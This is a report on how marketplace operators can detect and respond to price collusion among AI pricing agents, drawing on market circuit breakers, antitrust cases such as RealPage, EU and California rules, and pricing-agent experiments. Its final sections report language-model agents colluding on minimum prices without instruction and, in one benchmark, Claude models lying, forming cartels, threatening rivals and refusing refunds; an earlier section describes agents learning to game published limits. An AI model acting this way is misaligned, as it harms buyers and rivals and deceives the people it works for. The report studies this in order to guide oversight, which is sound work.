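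The researchers also gave two robot arms and a small robot car the job of collecting blocks. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its earnings to block the other arm, and the car began an auction between the two arms. With the scheme, the agents avoided collusion and some looked for partners to report. The demonstration is striking but very small. The paper's comparison with other defences is less useful, because the scheme's perfect scores seem to follow from assuming that no attack ever begins.

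It is unclear how well informers would work against tacit collusion. Idowu and colleagues expect rewards for confession to be particularly effective against it, because each agent risks being reported by the other. But an agent can confess only to something it recognises as collusion, and two pricing agents that have learned by trial and error not to undercut each other have made no plan that either could report. The scheme still depends on an honest operator that can tell whether a report is true, so the operator has to judge evidence instead of searching for collusion. And a deposit large enough to deter a rich firm may keep a small one out of the market.

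### Payments and taxes that learn

Earlier researchers tried to let the operator learn the right incentives instead of setting them by hand. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planning agent to simple social dilemmas and related games. The planner watches two learning agents and gives them extra rewards or penalties. It predicts how each reward or penalty will change what the agents learn next, and chooses those that move them towards cooperation. Agents that would otherwise have learned to act selfishly learned to cooperate.

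In some games, cooperation lasted after the payments stopped. In others, the planner had to keep paying, although the amounts it needed fell over time. This difference arises because payments can change agents' habits without changing the underlying game. If each agent does best by cooperating as long as the other does, a temporary payment can be enough to get them started. In a true social dilemma, the agents have a reason to return to their old behaviour as soon as the payments stop, so an operator in that kind of dispute should plan to keep the incentive permanently.

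*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to taxes. In its simulated economy, agents gather materials, trade them and build houses, while a planner learns which tax rates best combine equality with productivity. The learned taxes scored 16% better on this combination than a well-known formula from economics. The agents were also learning, and some reduced their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The taxes were never removed, so the result is not evidence that good behaviour continues without them.

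### Trading halts and the rush to get out first

Stock exchanges have long used standing rules to halt trading. In 1988, after the previous year's crash, the United States introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading when a share index falls by a set amount. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the US rules in force when it was written. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply near the end of the day.

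The rule is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a particular fall is justified. But traders can see the halt coming. Suppose an investor buys $200 of shares, $150 of it with borrowed money. A 25% fall would wipe out the investor's own $50. The investor can sell while the market is open but not once it closes, so the safe choice is to sell before the halt. If many investors do this at once, they push the price towards the level that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

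Chen, Petukhov and Wang derive the effect from a model with two kinds of investor, one more optimistic than the other. As the price nears the limit, the optimists reduce their borrowing, so the price increasingly reflects the pessimists' views. Prices become more volatile and are more likely to fall to the limit than they would be without the rule. The circuit breaker makes very large swings within a day less common but medium-sized ones more common. The model leaves out some of the problems that halts are meant to solve, such as traders lacking information, so it shows possible harms without weighing them against all the benefits.

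China provides the best-known test. After violent price movements in 2015, its regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit the first limit, then hit the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

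These events look like a magnet effect, but prices were already falling, and we can't know what would have happened on those two days without the circuit breaker. The two limits were also only two percentage points apart, so a market that reached the first was already close to the second. Later studies give some support to the magnet effect as an explanation. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed how prices adjusted to new information and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese shares with their own daily price ceilings. The pull of those ceilings grew as a market-wide halt became more likely, sixfold on one measure. The 2024 version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*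 reports data that fit its model, including a jump in trading as a halt approaches. But Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, still describe the true effects of circuit breakers as controversial.

Operators of AI agents could easily create the same incentive. If a shared computer stops accepting jobs when its queue is 90% full, an agent that knows the rule has a reason to submit its jobs early once the queue reaches 80%. This incentive should be weaker when the halt is very short, like the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash, because an agent loses little by waiting.

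In the model of Chen, Petukhov and Wang, a trading halt changes how traders behave, so records from before the halt existed will understate how often it will trigger. An operator that predicts ten pauses a month from old logs may get many more, so it should start with a loose limit and tighten it later.

### Rules that agents learn to get around

Agents adapt to standing rules, as in the rush to sell before a halt. When a limit is published, every agent can learn exactly how far it can go. Under *Institutional AI*'s rules, for instance, a firm can recover its good standing only if a measure of market concentration is at or below 0.65. With two firms, the measure is the sum of their squared market shares, so one firm could hold 77% of a product's sales and still pass. The check on specialisation might catch it, but an agent could learn that limit too. *Institutional AI* warns that agents may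 game fixed limits.

Agents can also escape their record. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly alter a penalised agent and release it under a new name at almost no cost. A marketplace can reduce this problem by attaching penalties and deposits to the principal instead of the agent, if it knows who the principal is.

Even if no agent tries to cheat, the designer of a rule cannot foresee every case. Suppose the marketplace in the earlier example has adopted the lasting advantage, and A holds the place at a price of 12. A's supplier then raises A's cost per unit from 10 to 13. If A raises its price, it loses its protection, and a cheaper rival can take all its customers. If it doesn't, it loses 1 on every sale. A person reviewing the case would see at once that A has done nothing wrong. A tougher rule that gave all future sales to whoever was cheapest on the first day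 would be even worse, because no efficient newcomer could compete. Johnson and colleagues rejected that version partly for this reason.

Advocates can reply that operators can revise a rule. The US authorities revised their rule for halting stock trading after 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the reopening, the fall reached the next limit, 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The first halt had come after a fall of only about 4.5%. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises, so the rule had grown stricter without anyone deciding that it should. The authorities replaced points with percentages and required much larger falls to stop trading.

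*Institutional AI* suggests an orderly way to revise the rules. Its rules are in a public file with a unique fingerprint, and the log links every penalty to the version in force at the time. An operator can then change one limit, compare the results before and after, and search the log for loopholes. If the operator reviews the rules on fixed dates, principals also know when the rules might change.

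How well this works depends on how fast the agents learn. Suppose agents that evade a rule cost buyers $1,000 a day, and each revision of the rule costs $12,000 and stops the evasion until the agents find another way around it. The table shows the average cost per day.

| Time agents need to evade the rule | Revise every 30 days | Revise every 60 days | Never revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $400 | $700 | about $1,000 |
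| 5 days | $1,233 | $1,117 | about $1,000 |

In this example, revising the rule is worthwhile only if the revision costs less than the harm it prevents before agents get around it. A revision costs $12,000 and prevents $30,000 of harm if the agents learn slowly, but only $5,000 if they learn fast, so no revision schedule is worthwhile for fast learners. The reply is therefore strongest for rules that are hard to evade or cheap to revise, and it may fail against capable agents that can find the gaps in a new rule within hours.

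A schedule for reviewing rules also needs an exception for rules that fail immediately. China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker after four trading days, and a review planned for the end of the quarter would have come too late. But if an operator can suspend its own rules whenever it likes, principals have less reason to rely on them.

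## The case against letting the operator decide alone

The approaches described so far leave the final decision with the operator, which often makes money from the agents it is supposed to judge. A fourth view is that the operator is an interested party, so someone outside should limit when it may intervene, say when it must, and hear complaints from those affected. The arguments for this view come from competition law, content moderation and online poker, not from work on AI agents.

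### Earning a commission on collusion

The two sellers in the earlier example charge 12 when they compete and 15 when they collude. Suppose the marketplace operator takes 5% of every sale. With 100 buyers a day, the operator earns 60 if the sellers compete and 75 if they collude. Collusion makes the buyers pay 300 more a day, of which the operator gets 15.

The result changes if the operator charges a flat fee, or if the higher price drives some buyers away:

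| Operator's daily income | Price 12, 100 buyers | Price 15, 100 buyers | Price 15, 90 buyers | Price 15, 75 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% commission | 60 | 75 | 67.50 | 56.25 |
| Fee of 0.60 per sale | 60 | 60 | 54 | 45 |

An operator paid by commission gains from the collusion unless more than a fifth of the buyers leave. An operator paid a flat fee never gains from it, and loses money as soon as anyone leaves. In the intervention threshold, H is negative for the commission-paid operator while its buyers stay, so if it counted only its own income, it would not intervene however likely collusion was.

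Outside penalties can change this. A month of collusion earns the operator an extra 450, so a 1% chance of a fine of 45,000 would cancel the gain. *Institutional AI* applied the same condition to colluding firms, but here the penalty needs to deter the operator.

Operators can reply that the need to protect their reputation already restrains them, because overcharged shoppers will go elsewhere. That is plausible where shoppers can easily compare prices. It fails if prices elsewhere are just as high, and operators may be able to influence those prices. Varona (2026), in *Amazon Should Be Barred From Price Fixing, Calif. AG Says*, reports that California's attorney general alleges Amazon pressured vendors to raise their prices on competing retailers' websites. If the allegation is true, shoppers who left Amazon for a better price would have been less likely to find one.

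Outsiders may also need protection from the operator itself. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) announces that the state has joined the Federal Trade Commission and other states in suing Amazon, alleging that it illegally overcharged businesses that bid in auctions for advertising space on its platform. Bidders in such an auction have few ways to check whether they were overcharged, since the operator sets the rules and holds the records.

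### eBay and outside shopping agents

The same self-interest can make an operator too strict. In 2026 eBay changed its user agreement to prohibit agents that place orders without a person reviewing them. Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, could still browse the site until recently. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, relays The Verge's report about a user who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale. After several weeks the agent could no longer retrieve listings and reported that eBay had blocked it. When The Verge tried other searches, access was inconsistent.

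eBay has legitimate reasons to restrict outside agents. In October, The Verge found that Muse could tie up items on The RealReal, a site for secondhand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. Other shoppers could have lost the chance to buy them. eBay also blocks unauthorised scraping, including the collection of its data to train models.

But eBay also has commercial reasons to restrict outside agents. It is building its own AI features for discovery and selling, and it is negotiating with potential partners over access for their agents. *AI agents*, by the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), points out that a shopping site loses data on its customers' behaviour when they buy through somebody else's agent. Keeping agents out therefore protects the site's data as well as its users. eBay told The Verge that it has no blanket ban, but it did not explain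 why Muse lost access, so outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered.

Other retailers have set different limits. Amazon blocks outside agents from browsing or shopping, Target allows some browsing, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shopping agents. This range of policies suggests that protecting users does not require a complete ban, though the sites differ in what they sell and how they earn money.

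One way to separate the two motives is to check whether a rule depends on what an agent does or on who owns it. A limit on how long any agent can hold an item in a cart would protect shoppers from both Muse and eBay's own agents. A rule that exempts the operator's agents, or those of partners that pay for access, needs further justification. An outside reviewer could apply this test without knowing what the operator's managers were thinking.

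### Rents set by shared software

Courts and legislators have already taken some of these decisions away from operators. The most detailed example concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage resembles a marketplace that offers its sellers a pricing agent.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) gives the US government's account of how RealPage's software worked. Competing landlords sent RealPage private data on their leases every day, including how many tenants had renewed, on what terms and at what price. RealPage used this data to recommend rents to those landlords' rivals. The government argues that landlords compete harder for tenants when they cannot see each other's private data, and that widespread use of the software aligned their prices. The statement concerns Willow Bridge, a landlord that manages more than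 240,000 homes and settled in July 2026.

RealPage's settlement with the government, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), sets rules for how the company must design its product. The software may not use rivals' private data when it recommends a rent, with a narrow exception for properties that lack a history of their own. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old and does not come from active leases. Any limit on how far a recommendation can move in a day must be the same for rises and falls. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting one.

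A monitor whom the government selects and RealPage pays will check compliance for three years. The monitor can inspect the code, interview staff and ask how the models were trained. Most of these terms concern the product's input data and features, so the monitor can find a breach without proving that any particular rent resulted from collusion. That makes the terms a useful model for supervising AI agents.

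The RealPage settlement terms are a weaker precedent than they look. No court tried the facts, RealPage admitted nothing, and Rico (2025) reported that it paid no damages under the deal. The terms bind RealPage but not other makers of pricing software. In May, Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge had approved the settlement, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. In June, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) said that a group of states' case against RealPage and three property managers was still under way.

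Renters did get money from a separate set of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cites a 15 October filing showing that a court in Tennessee approved the settlements. The first suit dates from late 2022, so compensation took almost four years.

### Rules in California, France and the EU

California has gone further than a settlement with one company by passing a law on pricing algorithms. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to petrol companies, quotes the main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. It forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade,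 and it forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others to adopt the price it recommends.

The definition covers both private and public data, so it is wider than the restrictions on RealPage, but it leaves out a seller whose pricing agent nobody else uses. For a marketplace that supplies pricing agents to its sellers, the rule on coercion may matter most. If the marketplace hides the listings of sellers who reject its recommended price, a court might well call that coercion. The same could apply to a remedy in the earlier worked example, where the operator forces two suspected colluders onto fixed prices for a month. If the operator calculated those prices from competitors' data, it could break the law while trying to stop collusion.

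The law also makes it easier to sue. A plaintiff has to show that a conspiracy is plausible, but need not allege facts that rule out independent decisions by each firm. A companion law raised the penalties. Courts have had little time to settle what the new provisions mean. A case about petrol stations is one of the first to rely on them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*.

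France has so far chosen advice over new rules. In Opinion 26-A-05 of 17 July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence reports a warning from the companies and bodies it consulted that algorithmic collusion could appear in online shopping if agents begin to negotiate prices. The Autorité is also concerned that agents will favour their makers' own services. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for agents. The Autorité asks authorities to enforce existing law fully and to try non-binding guidance before new rules. The opinion does not require operators to intervene in disputes.

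The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor these systems. If a deployer has reason to consider that using one may present a risk, the deployer must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. "Reason to consider" is a much lower standard than proof, so the Act comes close to supporting early intervention.

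This duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The duty concerns risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the high-risk uses include recruitment, education and credit assessment. The Act would probably not apply at all to two agents that overcharge people for washing machines, but it would probably cover two that screen job applicants for the same employer. If a dispute between the screening agents led to discrimination, the employer would have to stop using them.

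### When knowledge creates a duty to act

Under these measures, a marketplace operator's duty depends on its own part in the collusion. None of them requires the operator to stop every instance of collusion it learns about.

An operator that owns the agents, or supplies the tool that aligns their prices, has to stop once it knows about the alignment, because continuing would make it a knowing participant. An operator can also be liable for helping, even if it sells nothing itself. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in markets where it did not trade.

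Principals can become liable by staying silent. *Eturas* (2016), from the same court, concerned an online booking system whose operator sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. If a firm learns from its logs that its agent has accepted a rival's offer to keep prices up, it should therefore reject the offer openly, not just hope the agent ignores it.

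The legal position is least clear for a marketplace that only hosts other people's agents. It may have no legal duty to end collusion among them, even though it is often the only party that can see the collusion. Those who want outside limits on operators could reasonably ask that the marketplace be required to act, at least by reporting the collusion to a competition authority.

If such a duty applied only to what the operator knows, the operator could avoid it by not looking. The AI Act addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor as well as to suspend. A rule for marketplaces would need both requirements, or it would punish the operators that check most carefully.

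### Notice, reasons and appeal

Limits on the operator also have to protect the agents' principals, who may have done nothing wrong. Social networks and online marketplaces have long faced this problem when they remove posts and suspend accounts. The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organisations and academics first published in 2018, ask platforms to publish enforcement figures, tell users which rule they broke, and let them appeal to someone who was not involved in the first decision.

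The EU's Digital Services Act turns much of this into law. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a user's content or account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, to give specific reasons. These include the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools.
- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and forbids the platform to decide complaints by automated means alone.
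- Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period.

Lawmakers wrote these articles for people's posts and listings, and it is unclear how far they cover a marketplace that suspends a pricing agent for its conduct. But the procedure transfers fairly easily. A useful notice would include the dates and prices that raised suspicion, the rule in question, and the length of the suspension. It should go to the seller as well as the agent, since the agent may not pass it on and cannot decide whether to change supplier or call a lawyer.

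Article 20 also covers people who reported something to the platform and got no result. This matters for collusion, where the victims are usually third parties. If only suspended sellers can complain, every appeal pushes the operator towards doing less. Buyers who can challenge a refusal to act put some pressure on it to do more.

Agents can learn to stay just inside a limit they know, so the notice should disclose the conduct and the evidence but not the exact alarm threshold, which only the reviewer needs to see.

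### How often moderators are wrong

Published error rates show that wrongful penalties are common enough for appeals to matter. In January 2025 Meta, which had been removing millions of items a day from its platforms, estimated that one or two of every ten may not have broken its rules. Meta had some reason to stress these mistakes because it was announcing that it would relax its moderation, but operators rarely make such admissions about their own accuracy.

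The figure covers content removals, and collusion is probably harder to judge. A reviewer can often assess an offensive post on its own, but can tell little from a price without knowing the seller's costs and its rivals' behaviour.

Operators and regulators also publish how many decisions are reversed on appeal, but these numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a marketplace suspends 1,000 agents and is wrong about 150 of them. Half of the 150 innocent principals appeal, and so do a tenth of the 850 guilty ones. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 75 of 160 decisions, or 47%, although only 15% of the suspensions were wrong. The agents of the other 75 innocent principals stay suspended. To learn its true error rate, an operator would have to let an outsider examine a random sample of its decisions, including cases where it decided to do nothing.

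### Poker winnings

Online poker sites show how an operator can correct the results of collusion as well as punish it. Large sites such as PokerStars forbid players from secretly sharing information about their cards. When a site concludes that players have colluded, it can confiscate money from their accounts and use it to compensate the players they cheated.

This is practical in poker because the site holds the players' money and has a record of every hand, including cards that the other players never saw. One player's gain is also mostly another's loss, apart from the site's fee, so the site can work out roughly who should be repaid. If two colluders took $6,000 from four players and have $4,500 left in their accounts, the site can repay each victim three-quarters of their loss.

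The operator's incentives depend on where the confiscated money goes. A site that kept it would profit from finding players guilty. If it all goes to the victims, that motive disappears, although the site still has to pay for the investigation. Because the refunds come from the colluders' money, the site also has less reason to reject valid claims than a company that pays victims with its own money.

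A marketplace could copy this by holding sellers' earnings for a while before paying them out. Each day, the colluding sellers in the example take in 1,500 and overcharge buyers by 300. One week of withheld earnings comes to 10,500, enough to refund 35 days of overcharging. But honest sellers would also have to wait a week for their money, which could hurt small firms most. The refund also depends on knowing that the price should have been 12, and a marketplace has no equivalent of the recorded cards to prove it.

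### Fast agents and slow appeals

Outside review takes too long. The RealPage cases took years, and even an efficient appeal takes days, while pricing agents can change prices many times in an afternoon. If the operator had to wait for permission to intervene, most of the harm in a fast dispute would be done before anyone ruled on it.

The usual answer is to act provisionally and review the decision afterwards. Willow Bridge had to comply with its settlement before the court decided whether to approve it. The European Commission ordered Meta, as an interim measure, to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act lets a platform restrict an account immediately if it gives its reasons by the time the restriction begins.

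An operator can intervene earlier if an outside review follows quickly. Suppose pausing two sellers costs them $1,000 a day if they are innocent and, however long the pause lasts, has a 30% chance of preventing $200,000 of harm if they are colluding. If the review takes 30 days, a mistaken pause costs $30,000, and the operator should pause the sellers only if the probability of collusion is above 33%. If the review takes two days, a mistaken pause costs $2,000 and the threshold falls to about 3%. In the earlier example, the probability of collusion after the alarm was 27%, so the operator should pause the sellers if the review takes two days but not if it takes 30.

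It also needs enough reviewers. The alarm in that example flagged 67 pairs out of 1,000. At four hours each, one person would need nearly seven working weeks to review them. A marketplace with a million pairs could not review every flagged pair by hand, so reviewers would have to focus on contested cases and a random sample of the rest.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the review is late. It is safer for principals if a pause ends automatically unless a reviewer extends it, which gives the operator a reason to supply its evidence promptly. If the agents could delete records or attack other systems, that rule would be reckless, and the pause should continue until a reviewer lifts it. Permanent bans and confiscation of money can usually wait for the review, because the operator can keep the agent paused and the money on hold in the meantime.

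Outside review becomes useful once the agents' work reaches customers or a dispute involves somebody else's agent, because the company's mistakes can then harm others. It adds little when a company's own coding agents keep undoing each other's work and nobody else is affected. In that case the company suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, so it has good reason to decide well.

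## Can an operator tell harmful collusion or exploitation from ordinary competition?

All four views on intervention work only if an employee, an automatic rule or an outside reviewer can recognise the harm. Economists have studied this problem in simple pricing programs for years and still disagree about what a high price proves. An operator that knows the sellers' costs can often tell that prices are too high. Finding out why is harder, and the reason affects which remedy could work and whether anyone deserves a penalty.

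### How pricing programs learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores, one for each price in each situation. Each of two sellers could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After every round, a program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

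new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the future counts (0.95 in the main tests). The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to whichever price has the highest score.

The last term is how a program can learn that a price cut that raises profit today can lower it over time. The two sellers in the earlier example each earn 250 a day when both charge 15. With δ at 0.95, earning 250 a day forever is worth 5,000. A seller that cuts its price to 14 earns 400 today, but if its rival responds by charging 14 too, each earns 200 a day from tomorrow on, which is worth 4,000 at that point. The score for cutting therefore moves towards 400 + 0.95 × 4,000, or 4,200. This is less than 5,000, so the program learns to keep its price at 15.

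Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtained:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (fully collusive profit − competitive profit)

In the example, each seller earns 100 when they compete at a price of 12 and 250 when they collude at 15. At a price of 14, each earns 200, so Δ is 67%. In the experiments, Δ averaged between 70% and 90% across all the learning settings the researchers tried. It was lower with three or four sellers, but still substantial.

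The programs were not instructed to collude and could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with a cut of its own, and both then gradually returned to the old price. When the programs had no memory of past prices, they could not punish price cuts, and they priced almost competitively. This is good evidence that the punishments kept prices high.

### German petrol stations

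Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. They had the prices of every petrol station in Germany from 2016 to 2018, when pricing software became widely available. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, which was true of about 30% of stations.

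Well-managed stations might be more likely both to buy software and to earn more. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but the effect depended on the competition:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
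| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +38% |

An earlier draft put the last figure at 28%, so its exact size is uncertain. The published version, Assad and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern in three-station markets, where margins rise only if all three stations adopt.

Stations with no rivals did not gain, which suggests that the software did not raise margins just by predicting demand better. Where two stations competed, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, which is consistent with software that needs time to learn. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers never saw the software. German stations must also report price changes in real time, which makes it unusually easy for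 rivals to follow one another's prices.

A marketplace operator could do this study better than Assad and colleagues, because it may know which sellers use agents and when they started using them.

### High prices by mistake

Critics of the early experiments point out that the programs learned slowly. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs with mid-range settings took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but add that prices began to rise much earlier.

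The results may also depend on the type of program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude.

The most important objection is that a high price may come from a failure to learn. A program that has rarely tried a low price has little data on how much that price earns. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina et al., 2024) describes experiments by Abada and Lambin in which programs with too little memory to threaten anyone still charged high prices, because they had explored too little. It also describes a result by Hansen and colleagues about identical programs that try the same prices at the same time. In the two-seller example, such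 programs would both try 14 on the same day and earn 200 each. Neither would ever undercut alone, so neither would learn that doing so earns 400.

This objection explains only part of what Calvano and colleagues found. At one typical setting, about half of their sessions ended with each program pricing as well as it could against the other. On average, the programs in these tests lost only about 0.2% of their possible profit by pricing imperfectly. Some programs probably charge high prices because they have learned to punish price cuts, and others because they have learned too little.

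Buyers pay the same whether a seller's agent keeps its price high because it has explored too little or because it expects punishment for undercutting, but an operator would need different remedies. In the first case, the agent may cut its price once someone shows it that undercutting is profitable. In the second, undercutting is unprofitable, so the operator has to change what happens after a price cut.

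### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can stay high even when sellers don't threaten each other and each pursues its own profit, which many economists have assumed to be impossible. In their model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning that in the long run it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices. Prices can then stay high even if the second seller draws its own at random from a fixed probability distribution, without reacting to the first seller's prices.

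The two-seller example shows how this can work. Suppose that B charges 12 on 60% of days and 15 on the other 40%, whatever A does. A's average daily profit then depends on its own price as follows:

| A's price | A's average daily profit |
|---|---|
| 11 | 100 |
| 12 | 140 |
| 13 | 120 |
| 14 | 160 |
| 15 | 100 |

A learns to charge 14. B then sells to every buyer on the days it charges 12, and earns 120 a day on average. Both sellers earn more than the 100 they would get by competing at 12, and buyers pay 12.80 on average. A is only charging the price that earns it the most, and B cannot threaten A because B never reacts to what A does.

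The proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but the paper's numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of it. If the first seller uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, neither seller can gain by switching to a different algorithm.

A test for punishment would miss this. If the operator temporarily lowered A's price to see whether B retaliates, B would not react and would look innocent. A search for secret agreements would also find nothing. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that US law has relied on banning such agreements for more than a century.

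Another test can catch this arrangement. It measures how much more a seller would have earned if, on all the days it charged a particular price, it had charged a different one. Economists call this shortfall "swap regret". In the example, B earned nothing on the days it charged 15, when it could have earned 300 by charging 13. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by two other groups showing that if neither of two sellers has swap regret in the long run, their average price must be competitive. So if prices stay high, at least one seller must have swap regret.

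A marketplace has most of the data it needs for this calculation, but it would have to estimate how many buyers a different price would have attracted. The test can show that a seller isn't competing as hard as it could, but not that it means to collude, because a seller might also fail the test if it is badly run or is saving scarce stock.

### Language models learn much faster

The objection about speed largely no longer applies to pricing agents built on language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer claim to have run the first experiment on whether these agents collude without being told to. They put GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues used, told them to maximise long-run profit, and let them keep short notes between rounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that such agents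 reach prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much the GPT-4 agents colluded, and their notes included concerns about price wars.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game among three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence, since identical sellers would also charge the same price if they competed. How far that price is above cost is more important evidence.

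Lee's experiment measured this for small, cheap models from four companies. Four sellers, each with a cost of 1, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was 2.05. The table shows the last 50 rounds of markets in which all four sellers used the same model.

| Model | Average price | Share of possible collusive gain (Δ) | Runs in which prices settled |
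|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

An operator needs to look at prices as well as profits. The GPT agents' prices usually drifted so high that many buyers stopped buying, which left the sellers worse off too. An operator that looked only at profits would conclude that these agents had competed fiercely. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which they described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and earned less than half the competitive profit.

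The agents also punished each other less than the Q-learning programs did. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut an agent by at least a cent, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18% of the time. Their prices mostly stayed high because the agents had stopped reacting.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached a Δ of 92%, higher than either model on its own, while markets with one agent of each model averaged 2%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the two-seller example, undercutting leaves a seller ahead for the first three days, so an agent that considers only those three days will undercut even if its rival would hold the price for a year. An operator can't assume a market is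 safe because its sellers' agents come from several AI companies.

Training also changes how agents behave. In Vending-Bench Arena, a benchmark in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This suggests that an operator should repeat its tests whenever a seller changes models, because a new version can behave very differently in the same market. It also suggests that training an agent to resist exploitation may make it more likely to exploit others.

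All of these results come from simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that firms have used language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data, so there is no equivalent yet of the German petrol study.

### What agents' messages reveal

Most language-model agents write down their reasoning, and many send each other messages in plain English. If two agents agree in writing on a minimum price, the operator has little need for a statistical test. It is harder to know what to conclude when the operator finds no such evidence.

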